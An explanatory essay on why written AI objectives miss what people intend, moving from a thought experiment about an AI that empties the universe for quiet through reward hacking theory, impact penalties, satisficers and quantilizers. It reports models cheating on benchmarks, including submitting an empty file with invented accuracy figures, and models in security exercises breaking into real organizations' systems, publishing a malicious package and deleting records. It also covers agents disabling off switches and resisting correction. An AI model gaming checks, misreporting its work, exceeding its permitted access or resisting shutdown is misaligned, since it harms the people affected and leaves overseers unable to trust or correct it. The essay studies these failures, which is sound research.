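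It still wouldn't follow that the AI should remove any matter. Like the AI in Metzinger's thought experiment, it could be satisfied with a lifeless planet. But Knutsson lists several reasons why killing everyone might fail to minimize suffering. Without people, there would be room for more wild animals, many of which starve or die young. If all the animals died too, creatures that suffer could evolve again. And if people survived, they might reduce suffering elsewhere in the universe.

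He offers these points as reasons to doubt that killing everyone would ever be the best option, but a superintelligence might take some of them as reasons to be more thorough. If rock and water can produce animals again, an AI that wants to end suffering for good has a reason to remove the rock and water too. This is probably the most plausible way for a humane-sounding goal to lead to removing matter. But the AI could more easily stay and stop life from starting again. It could also do this on other planets, but only if it kept enough matter for its spacecraft and itself.

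### Quiet as a means to computing

An AI might want quiet only because noise interferes with its work. Passing trucks disturb sensitive instruments, and heat and stray radiation cause errors in quantum computers. An AI that needed extremely precise measurements might ban traffic, close airports or clear a continent.

It would also have a reason to want a colder universe. By a result in physics called Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses at least

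$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to roughly $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. At 3 kelvin, close to the present temperature of deep space, it is 100 times less. An AI that wanted to do as much computing as possible might therefore put out the stars and save their hydrogen for later.

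This AI would use matter as fuel and building material, so throwing any away would reduce how much it could compute. From a distance, the result might still look like the dark, nearly still universe in the speculation. An AI seeking quiet would empty the universe only if it valued quiet for its own sake, or as a means to something that doesn't need matter.

### What quiet means in physics

Sound is a vibration that travels through a medium such as air, water or rock. The gas between the stars is too thin for any ear to hear sound there, so nearly all of the universe is already silent in the everyday sense. An AI that aimed only to stop sound in the Earth's air could remove the atmosphere, which is less than a millionth of the planet's mass. This would kill nearly everyone but leave almost all the matter in place.

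If "quiet" means that nothing moves, matter is a bigger problem, because the atoms in any warm object constantly jiggle. Cooling slows them down, but no finite process reaches absolute zero, and according to quantum mechanics some motion would remain even there. So an AI whose objective was to stop all motion would have a reason to remove the atoms themselves. But quantum fields fluctuate in empty space too, so the AI would have to work out whether its objective counts those fluctuations as motion.

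Removing atoms is also much harder than it sounds. Energy and electric charge can change form or place, but their totals stay the same. Nobody has ever seen a process that changes the number of protons and neutrons minus the number of their antimatter counterparts. An AI could turn the Earth into radiation by combining it with an equal mass of antimatter, but every known way of making that antimatter would produce just as much new matter. The explosion would also release about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 90 million years, which would make things much worse for an AI that counted radiation as noise.

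Instead, the AI could drop matter into black holes, which would hide it from the rest of the universe but keep its mass. Physicists expect black holes to evaporate into radiation eventually, but one with the mass of the Sun would take around $10^{67}$ years. The AI also couldn't get to most of the galaxies that astronomers can see, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up and they are already too far away for anything launched today to reach.

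The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its lowest energy state. If it isn't, a bubble of lower-energy vacuum could form, expand at nearly the speed of light and change the properties of particles so much that no atom inside it would survive. Nobody knows a way to trigger this. For billions of years, cosmic rays have collided at far higher energies than any particle accelerator can reach, without destroying the universe. Even if someone did trigger it, the bubble would contain energy and particles of its own, and it would never reach the most distant galaxies.

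A reader of *Destroying the fabric of the universe as an instrumental goal* concludes that the plan is probably impossible even for a superintelligence that makes it its only priority. This seems right given current knowledge of physics, but the AI might still try. In the example with a discount factor of 0.99, giving up 50 points for an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 55 percent. But an AI patient enough to care about distant galaxies would accept much worse odds. If it valued permanent silence at a million points, it would give up 50 points for a one in 20,000 chance of success. The attempt could kill people even if it had no chance of emptying the universe.

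### Goals defined by particles

The amount of matter in the universe seems much easier to define than human welfare. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Tegmark (2014) argues that physical goals in general are easier to define, and he finds this worrying. For example, an AI told to maximize the number of souls that go to heaven might learn that there are no souls, which would make its goal meaningless. He thinks the only goals programmers can write today that are sure to stay well-defined as an AI gets smarter are about physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles.

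Tegmark says that, ignoring quantum effects, a fully defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But physics may have no well-defined end of time, and an arrangement the AI reached earlier usually wouldn't last. A quiet objective has this problem too. An AI that cares only about the final state could tolerate any amount of noise until then, while one that minimizes the total noise over all time, as in the worked example, has a reason to hurry.

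One of his examples, an AI that maximizes entropy, comes close to the speculation. Entropy is roughly a measure of disorder, and physicists can define it precisely. Leaving gravity aside, a closed system moves toward its maximum entropy, a state called heat death, in which everything is uniform and nothing changes. The AI would only be speeding up something that happens anyway, and the universe would still contain all its energy, spread out evenly.

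Tegmark concludes that an AI with a rigorously defined goal could do better by eliminating people, since humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem. This seems too strong, because his own list of definable quantities includes the fraction of matter that is in the form of humans. An AI that maximized this would make as many humans as it could, which might be horrible but would not be extinction. He is more convincing when he says that nobody has yet found a final goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable. "As little matter as possible" is at best definable, and only once someone has decided how to treat light, black holes and the energy of empty space.

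### The last agent

The AI itself is another obstacle to the plan. Its computers are made of matter and produce heat, so the universe can't be empty or quiet while it exists. A reader of *Destroying the fabric of the universe as an instrumental goal* sees a paradox, because the AI would surely want to check that it had destroyed everything, but it can't have destroyed everything if it survives to check. The reader adds that if the AI only wants to avoid seeing something, it could destroy itself and leave the universe alone.

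An AI with a sensor-directed objective could satisfy it by ending its own existence. Martin and colleagues' idealized agents seek death when their rewards are always negative and death counts as zero. This wouldn't work for an AI with a world-directed objective, since the noise would go on without it. But that AI doesn't need to see the result of its plan. It only has to expect the plan to work, just as people write wills to influence what happens after they die without expecting to check. Checking is useful only while the AI can still correct a mistake.

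The AI then has to decide whether it would reduce noise more by staying to guard against its return or by destroying itself. Suppose everything else is gone and the AI makes only 0.001 points' worth of noise per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses 0.1 points by staying forever. If it destroys itself and the old noise comes back, with nobody left to stop it, it loses 100 points. Staying is therefore better if the chance of the noise coming back is above one in 1,000. The AI can seldom be sure that the chance is lower than that across the whole universe, so a successful plan would most likely end with one small machine left, making as little noise as it can.

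An engineer could rule out this compromise by giving the AI 1 point for a universe with exactly no matter in it and 0 points for anything else. The AI would then have to remove itself too, and destroying the last machine would leave something behind, even if only hot gas. If the AI were completely certain that the laws of physics make exact emptiness impossible, every plan would score 0, so it would be indifferent between them and its behaviour would depend on its tie-breaking rule. But if it thought there was even a tiny chance that those laws were wrong, it would put all its effort into that chance.

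## Why a written objective misses what its authors want

Few people would ask an AI for an exactly empty universe, but a hospital manager might well ask one to keep the building quiet. Engineers would then have to turn her request into something a program can score. The result is a proxy objective, the goal that people actually write down or reward, standing in for what they want. Each obvious way of writing this one permits something the manager would hate:

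| What the engineers write | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Keep the average of the day's hourly readings below 35 decibels | An hour of drilling at 100 decibels, if the other 23 hours stay at 30 |
| Never let a sound exceed 50 decibels | Disconnecting the fire alarm |
| Keep the total noise in the building as low as possible | Locking everyone out |
| Get as few complaints about noise as possible | Hiding the complaints form |

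The engineers can add a rule against any problem they have thought of or seen, but nobody can list every problem in advance. If they exempt the fire alarm and protect the ventilation fans, the AI can still discharge the patients who snore. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the same difficulty with an AI that maintains a power grid's software and has to minimize outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the AI loosens the limits. It also alters the simulator that tests its code.

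A weak AI with one of these objectives might only put up "Silence" signs. A better planner will find more of the plans that the wording permits, so gaps in the wording matter more.

### Writing the wrong objective and learning a different one

The table shows specification failure, where the engineers write an objective that differs from what people want. Rogero (2026) describes a harmless example in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*. OpenAI wanted to give a model a nerdy personality and built a second program to score its answers. The scoring program happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several versions of ChatGPT started mentioning goblins all the time. The training worked, in the sense that the models learned to give answers that scored well.

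Training can also fail when the objective is right. Rogero cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who trained programs to find pneumonia in chest scans. The objective, correct diagnosis, was what people wanted. But some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, and the programs learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from. They did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Rogero counts this as reward hacking, though it seems closer to the case of the game-playing agent that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin.

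Both failures could happen in the hospital. Suppose the manager rates the AI's work accurately every morning, but the building was almost empty on all the nights she rated. "Keep people out" would then earn the same ratings as "keep the noise down without bothering anyone", and the AI could learn either objective. Better wording wouldn't help, because her ratings already reflect what she wants. She would need to train the AI on busier nights.

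### A theorem about proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an AI can improve its score on a proxy without any risk of making things worse. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect under people's true objective, and $J_2(\pi)$ the total it can expect under the proxy. The two objectives are hackable if there are two policies for which

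$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Suppose people prefer policy $\pi'$, but policy $\pi$ scores higher on the written objective, which is a proxy for what they want. An AI that switches from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ then raises its score and leaves people worse off. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy and the true objective are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot's proxy objective counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. The objectives are hackable because switching from the second plan to the first raises the proxy score but leaves the owner worse off.

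The proxy might instead count the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. If the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it, the objectives are unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the other rooms. But a robot that can choose at random could clean the attic on 60 percent of days and do nothing else, which scores 0.6 on the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Or it could clean the kitchen every day and the attic on half of them, which scores 0.5 but is worth 1.5. The first policy scores higher on the proxy but is worth less to the owner, so the objectives are hackable.

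A stochastic policy may leave choices to chance. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two objectives are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant, giving every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. Adjusting a stochastic policy's probabilities can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction the environment allows. If the two objectives rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small shift raises one sum and lowers the other.

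People seldom know what they want precisely enough to write a proxy that ranks every policy as they would. That leaves the constant proxy, which favors no policy over another and is the only one that is unhackable whatever people want. It is also the utility function of the indifferent agent. Even then, the theorem guarantees little. The constant proxy is unhackable only because nothing can raise its score, and the agent's tie-breaking rule may still select something terrible.

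Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score almost as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies with almost no randomness. It doesn't apply to a finite list of policies, where they prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly. A list of only two policies is an exception, because a proxy can only agree with people, disagree with them or rank the two equally, and none of these is a partial match that is still safe.

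The definition is so strict that a dishwashing robot's objective counts as hackable merely because people would rather the robot left the dishes and solved climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues agree that it may be. They also stress that a hackable objective is far from certain to be hacked. So the theorem rules out a guarantee of safety without implying that disaster will follow. It still gives reason to doubt that a narrow task such as "keep this building quiet" is safe because it is narrow, since a narrow objective leaves out most of what people value.

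### Leaving one thing out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study how much harm an objective can do when it leaves out something people value. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each. The robot's objective includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps raising its score on that objective for as long as it can. All the attributes draw on limited resources, so once those are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another.

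Suppose the hospital can spend 100 units of electricity, $q$ on machines that cancel noise and $a$ on fresh air. People's true utility is $\log_{10} q + \log_{10} a$, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The AI's objective includes only quiet.

| Units for quiet | Units for fresh air | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 3.20 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.40 |
| 90 | 10 | 2.95 |
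| 99 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At first people gain, because the hospital was too noisy. But the AI has no reason to stop at an even split. With every further tenfold cut in fresh air, people lose about another point, without limit, while the extra quiet becomes too small to notice. A short trial would have covered only the first two rows and looked like a success.

The loss occurs because the attributes have diminishing returns and fresh air can fall very low. If people simply added up the units, every row would be worth 100 and the AI would do no harm. If the law guaranteed 10 units of ventilation, the loss would stop at the third row. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version for any number of attributes. Under conditions such as diminishing returns, the AI will eventually push people's utility below any given level, however bad, if an attribute it ignores can fall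 far enough. This holds for every method of optimization.

They also apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but can put only two of these into the objective. Whichever two they choose, the total value to them eventually falls below where it started.

Adding something to an objective can do as much harm as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can stop an agent from pursuing the end. Suppose a medical charity cares only about cures. It gives its AI an objective that awards 1,000 points for each cure, and paying for one leaves the charity without savings for 2,500 days. Because cures require money, somebody adds 1 point for each day the charity has savings. An AI that maximizes the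 daily average would then keep the money and never fund a cure, since keeping it earns 1 point a day and funding cures earns about 0.4.

Marklund and colleagues estimate how much information a safe objective would need. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, and prove that the number of bits is at least

$$\frac{d}{p}$$

Here $p$ is roughly the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, and $d$ grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The formula divides by $p$ because most safe outcomes will turn out to be unreachable, so the objective has to identify many alternatives. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that an AI might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

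The bound can also be modest. If the safety threshold is 0.5, optimizing an arbitrary objective yields about 0.001, and $p$ is one in a billion, the formula gives about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is less than many language models take up. The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. But someone who learns that patients hate being locked out can guess that they would hate being locked in. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the bound would still be huge. In their model, random behaviour is safe and only a very competent agent causes a catastrophe, much as random keystrokes would almost never empty the universe.

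### What current models do

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models long computer tasks with shortcuts available. One task was to train a small prediction program and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that would check its work, found that the script never opened the trained program, and submitted an empty file in place of the program, along with invented accuracy figures.

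R1-Zero took shortcuts in 13.9 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. DeepSeek-V3 has the same design and initial training as R1-Zero, but its rate was only 0.6 percent. R1-Zero's later training consisted of reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on examples to imitate. This is good evidence that later training strongly affects how often a model cheats, but the two models differ in other ways too. Simple changes that closed off shortcuts cut cheating by 88 percent without making the models less successful. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones. Thaman gave each model only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a rate of zero doesn't mean that a model never cheats.

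Blocking shortcuts doesn't stop models from looking for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested models on new programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for an existing answer, mostly on the hardest problems. Some looked through the project's history for a later fix, and some searched the whole file system for a newer copy of the program. Gui thinks the models learned this habit in training environments where such searches worked.

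It is less clear that more capable models cheat more often. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) describes a test that models can pass only by cheating. For example, the instructions imply that the answer is 4, but the altered test accepts only 5. Rogero reports that more capable models generally cheated more on this benchmark, except for Claude models, while the opposite was true on another benchmark. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes hacking exercises in which every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, with no clear trend by capability. In one exercise, which a configuration error had made impossible, the model wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's own systems.

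Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task could be, in human working time, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to complete it half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither figure reliable.

### Break-ins during security exercises

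In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. Each model was doing a security exercise that required finding a secret string of text on a target machine. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it did because someone had set up the exercise incorrectly. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, leaving a gap similar to those in the hospital's noise rules.

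Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. To register, it needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When this failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

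Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data and deleted records.

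Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 percent. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the 30 percent may overstate how often they would do it in reality.

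The models caused the harm in order to complete an ordinary task. Anthropic found no sign that any of them had a goal beyond its exercise or tried to hide what it did, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

### Knowing what people meant

A superintelligence would surely understand what the manager meant by "quiet", as many people point out, and it could predict her horror at finding the doors locked. But in the formula for expected utility, this prediction affects only the probabilities of outcomes. The AI would expect her to probably call a locksmith, but it would value an empty building just as much as before. An AI whose only goal was silence could use its understanding of her to keep her from interfering.

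OpenAI's o3 showed this gap between understanding and motivation when it acknowledged that its plan for the graphics chip task went against the user's wishes. METR also tested whether instructions would stop it from planning to cheat on another task, running each version of the prompt 20 times. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
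| A request to stick to the intended methods | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request to avoid reward hacking | 70% |
| A request to take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

Each result differs from the original 80 percent by only two or three runs, so the difference could be chance. METR had also paid people to get high scores on its tasks, and it knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

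But this was an extreme case. Across another large set of METR's tasks, o3 cheated in only 0.7 percent of the runs. Language models also infer much of what people leave unsaid. A chatbot asked how to make a hospital quieter will probably suggest soft-closing doors and rubber wheels, without being told that the patients should stay. Clearer information can also change what models do. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorized the attack on the real company, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, in some cases perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Better understanding should help in cases like these, but o3 already understood that it was cheating.

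The engineers could try to make "do what the manager meant" the objective. They would then need a way to score it, and the obvious way is to ask her whether she is satisfied. But then the AI has a reason to mislead her whenever that is easier than doing what she meant. METR similarly warns that a model punished each time a monitor catches it cheating may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

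### Machines that stay unsure what people want

People can also correct an objective while the AI is working. In the hospital example, once the AI has moved 90 units to quiet, one more unit of fresh air is worth about nine times as much as one more unit of quiet. The manager could then tell the AI to work on the air instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular corrections like this lead to steady improvement, at least until people value further gains in every attribute about equally. This requires the AI to waste nothing, change the world slowly enough for people to react, and let them change its objective. An AI whose only objective is quiet would fail the last condition, because a switch to fresh air would count as a loss under that objective.

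In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposes a way to give machines a reason to accept correction. He argues that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out unsure what they are and learn about them from what people do.

Suppose such an AI considers turning the hospital's fans off at night. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that people would welcome this, which would be worth 10 points, and a 40 percent chance that it would harm them, which would cost 20. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI asks the manager first and she always judges correctly, it goes ahead only when the plan is good, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. So it asks. For the same reason, it would let her switch it off, since her decision tells it that the plan was probably bad. In general, if $u$ is the unknown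 value of a plan, then

$$E[\max(u, 0)] \ge \max(E[u], 0)$$

The left side is the value of leaving the decision to someone who knows $u$, and the right side is the best the AI can do alone.

The main objection is that this reason to defer disappears as the AI learns. Suppose it becomes 99 percent sure that people would welcome the plan, and the manager refuses one good plan in ten. Going ahead is now worth 9.7 and asking only about 8.9, so the AI goes ahead and has a reason to stop her from switching it off. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Ignoring her may do little harm if the AI is right about what people want, but she can no longer correct it if it is wrong.

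An AI that infers people's preferences from their behaviour could easily get them wrong, because engineers have to specify how it makes the inference. Ng and Russell showed that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. If the engineers tell the AI to treat a lack of complaints as a sign of contentment, it may sedate patients and then become increasingly certain that they are happy. It could recover from this mistake only if it still gave some probability to silent patients being unhappy. The engineers could try to include every possible relation between behaviour and preferences, but the AI would then need a way to decide which ones are plausible, and the engineers would have to specify that too.

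## Objectives meant to make an AI do little

Nobody can list every harm an AI might do while it keeps a hospital quiet. The engineers could instead add one general rule, such as "and change as little else as possible", or tell the AI to stop once the building is quiet enough. Limited goals like these are surprisingly hard to write, though they look like a sensible compromise between an AI with no goal, which is useless to the hospital, and one that pursues quiet without limit, which is dangerous.

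### A penalty for changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose giving an AI the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $u$ measures how well the AI does the task, $R$ measures how much it changes the world, and $\mu$ sets how much that change counts. $u$ has an upper limit, so no success at the task can make up for an enormous change.

To measure $R$, the AI compares the world as it is with a world in which it never turned on. The engineers pick billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how likely each combination of values is in each world, and $R$ is the largest difference between the two estimates for any combination. A world takeover would presumably disturb some of these facts, even though none of them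 is about takeovers.

The engineers also have to choose $\mu$. They could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But the first thing it does may be drastic. Say a modest plan scores 0.4 on the task with an impact of 3, and a drastic plan scores 1 with an impact of 5. Doing nothing is best until $\mu$ falls below 0.2, and then the drastic plan is best, so no value of $\mu$ makes the AI choose the modest plan. The two impacts could well be this close, because news that an AI had done anything at all might affect economic policy and the future of AI research.

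Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a way to get large benefits from low-impact AIs. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, one AI could calculate the horizontal aim of a laser and another the vertical aim. Each assumes that the other is switched off, so each expects the laser to miss and its own answer to change nothing. But combining AIs can be dangerous, since many that each change very little could together change a great deal. An AI that can rewrite itself might also alter the way it estimates $R$.

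### Sushi and vases

The result also depends heavily on the baseline, the state of the world with which the penalty compares the present one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested several baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. Their measure of change is

$$d = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

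In this formula, $R(x; s)$ is how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $s$, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. The current state is $s_t$, the baseline is $s'_t$, and $S$ is the set of all states. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger.

One gridworld is a restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as fast without touching the dish. If half of all possible states contain an uneaten dish, the agent can't reach that half once the customer has eaten. With the starting state as the baseline, the penalty then rises to about 0.5, although the agent did nothing to the food.

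Agents with this baseline learned to take the sushi off the belt, while an agent with no penalty left it alone most of the time. The rule was meant to keep the agent passive, but it gave the agent a reason to stop the customer from eating. A superintelligence with the same rule would have a reason to prevent every irreversible change it could, including meals and building work. Unlike an AI with a quiet objective, it would have a reason to preserve matter, because almost no state can be reached from an empty universe. But it might hold people in place so that the starting state stayed reachable.

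The obvious fix is to compare the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the meal no longer counts against the agent, and in the tests the agent left the sushi on the belt. But this baseline fails in a gridworld where a vase will fall off the end of the belt and break unless the agent rescues it. The agent earns 50 points for the rescue. Without the agent the vase would be broken, so an intact vase counts as a change, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. Many of the agents collected the 50 points and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

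Krakovna and colleagues got their best results with a baseline that is reset at each step to what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized for the rescue only once and has no reason to undo it. But the comparison has to include the action's predicted later effects. Otherwise, an agent that puts a vase on a belt isn't penalized when it breaks, because the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline.

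### Keeping other goals achievable

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by how much an action alters the agent's ability to achieve other goals:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the best total the agent could still get on goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The agent divides the penalty by the sum of the $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, multiplies it by a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts the result from its reward.

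For example, a robot carrying a box can save a little time by walking through a vase. If it does nothing, it could get 5 points on a goal about vases, 4 on one about clean floors and 1 on one about reaching the window, a total of 10. Breaking the vase changes these scores to 0, 3 and 1. The changes add up to a penalty of 6, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ the robot loses $0.67 \times 6/10 \approx 0.4$ points. If walking round the vase loses it only 0.1 points, it walks round.

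Turner and colleagues generated the other goals at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in one of their gridworlds. This is encouraging because the engineers don't have to know what people value. Damage to expensive equipment interferes with so many goals that a random handful will probably include some of them. But when $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. And when the baseline was the starting state, the agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person, much like the agent in the sushi restaurant.

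The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses to discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that is about to be turned off can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch increases what it can do. A penalty for losses alone would not penalize that, and the agents with such a penalty did disable the switch. But counting gains also discourages an agent from improving anything, as Krakovna and colleagues point out.

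A more recent method, from *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), raises the weight during use after each bad outcome and lowers it after each safe one. This kept violations close to a chosen rate in programming tasks and games. The method suits mistakes that people can survive and count, but it offers little protection against a catastrophe on the first attempt.

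### Stopping at good enough

Satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough, as when someone buys the first car that meets their needs. For example, an AI could satisfice by choosing a plan that it expects to make at least 9 paperclips.

Armstrong has argued that giving an AI a minimum number of paperclips to make barely restricts what it does. It could press a button that makes the paperclips. It could also seize the city's power supply and then press the button, because the target doesn't limit anything else it does. All plans that meet the target are equally acceptable, so the AI's choice depends on the order in which it finds them, much as an indifferent agent's choice depends on its tie-breaking rule.

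A satisficer may also turn itself into a maximizer. Let a coin toss give the AI either 8 paperclips or a choice between 9 now and 10 in a minute. A satisficer would take the 9, since 9 is enough. Before the toss, it therefore expects

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 9 = 8.5$$

paperclips, which is below its target. A maximizer would wait for the 10 and so expects 9. The satisficer can meet its target by rewriting itself as a maximizer, and its target gives it no reason to plan a way back. The example is contrived, and an AI that already expects 9 paperclips doesn't need to change. But it has no reason to avoid changing either, and for an AI that can edit its own code, becoming a maximizer may be one of the easiest ways to meet a target.

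An AI that only has to make an expected 9 paperclips or more would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of making ten billion, because the expected number is then 10. Engineers could rule out this gamble by capping the AI's utility, so that ten billion paperclips count for no more than 9. The AI is then a maximizer with a limited goal, and it may keep checking its work forever, like Bostrom's machine with its 32 paperclips.

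Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI with many goals would ever have enough. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they point out that a diver can have enough oxygen and still want to improve the world, a wish that has no limit. Similarly, an AI might satisfy most of its goals with one power plant and use the rest of the universe for the one that remains. Even an AI that only wants a particular car to be red could keep building defences against anyone who might repaint it. An AI that needed only a few solar systems would still start with ours.

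As with repeated inspections, the AI would stop if the penalty for effort were larger than the gain. But the engineers would have to define effort to include building a second machine to guard the car. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also from If Anyone Builds It, argues that "push on reality in the following direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than pushing a little and building nothing that pushes harder. This is an informal lesson from past attempts that nobody has proved, but the difficulty with the second machine illustrates it well.

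Companies also face commercial pressure not to build lazy AI. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, from the same site, reports that when some models acted a bit lazy, companies retrained them to try harder.

Other researchers keep the maximizer and change what it maximizes. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes risk-averse AIs for which each further unit of a resource is worth less than the one before. Recall the paperclip maximizer that would attempt a takeover at odds of one in a quadrillion, to make $10^{27}$ paperclips instead of $10^{12}$. If $n$ paperclips are worth only $\log_{10}(1+n)$ to it, the two amounts are worth about 27 and 12, and it needs a chance of success above

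$$\frac{12}{27} \approx 44\%$$

This would make a weak AI far more cautious. A superintelligence that was nearly certain to succeed would still attack.

*Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* goes further and looks for agents that have no utility function to maximize. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* instead accepts whatever preferences training gives an AI and recommends satisfying the ones that are easy to satisfy, as long as the AI hasn't been caught behaving dangerously. For instance, an AI that wants high scores might cooperate if it can get them without conflict. This helps only if the preferences that matter most to the AI are easy to satisfy, and Yudkowsky and Soares would expect at least one of them to be hard to satisfy.

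### Drawing from the best of what people do

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer also settles for less than the best plan, but its designers specify which other plans it may choose. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the method in its announcement *New paper* (2015). The designers start with a distribution of actions they trust, such as actions people might take, weighted by how likely people are to take them. The AI ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one at random.

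If the hospital has records of 10,000 night managers' efforts to reduce noise and $q$ is 0.01, the AI copies one of the 100 that worked best. It will probably oil some hinges or move a noisy trolley.

Keeping the best hundredth of the actions can make each of them at most 100 times as likely as before. In general, if $D(a)$ is the probability of an action under the trusted distribution, the quantilizer chooses it with probability

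$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Suppose one action in a million is catastrophic. With $q = 0.01$, the risk is at most one in 10,000, even if the catastrophic action has the highest score, in which case a maximizer would always choose it. The same bound holds for expected harm, and Taylor proved that no other strategy gets more expected utility under the same limit on harm.

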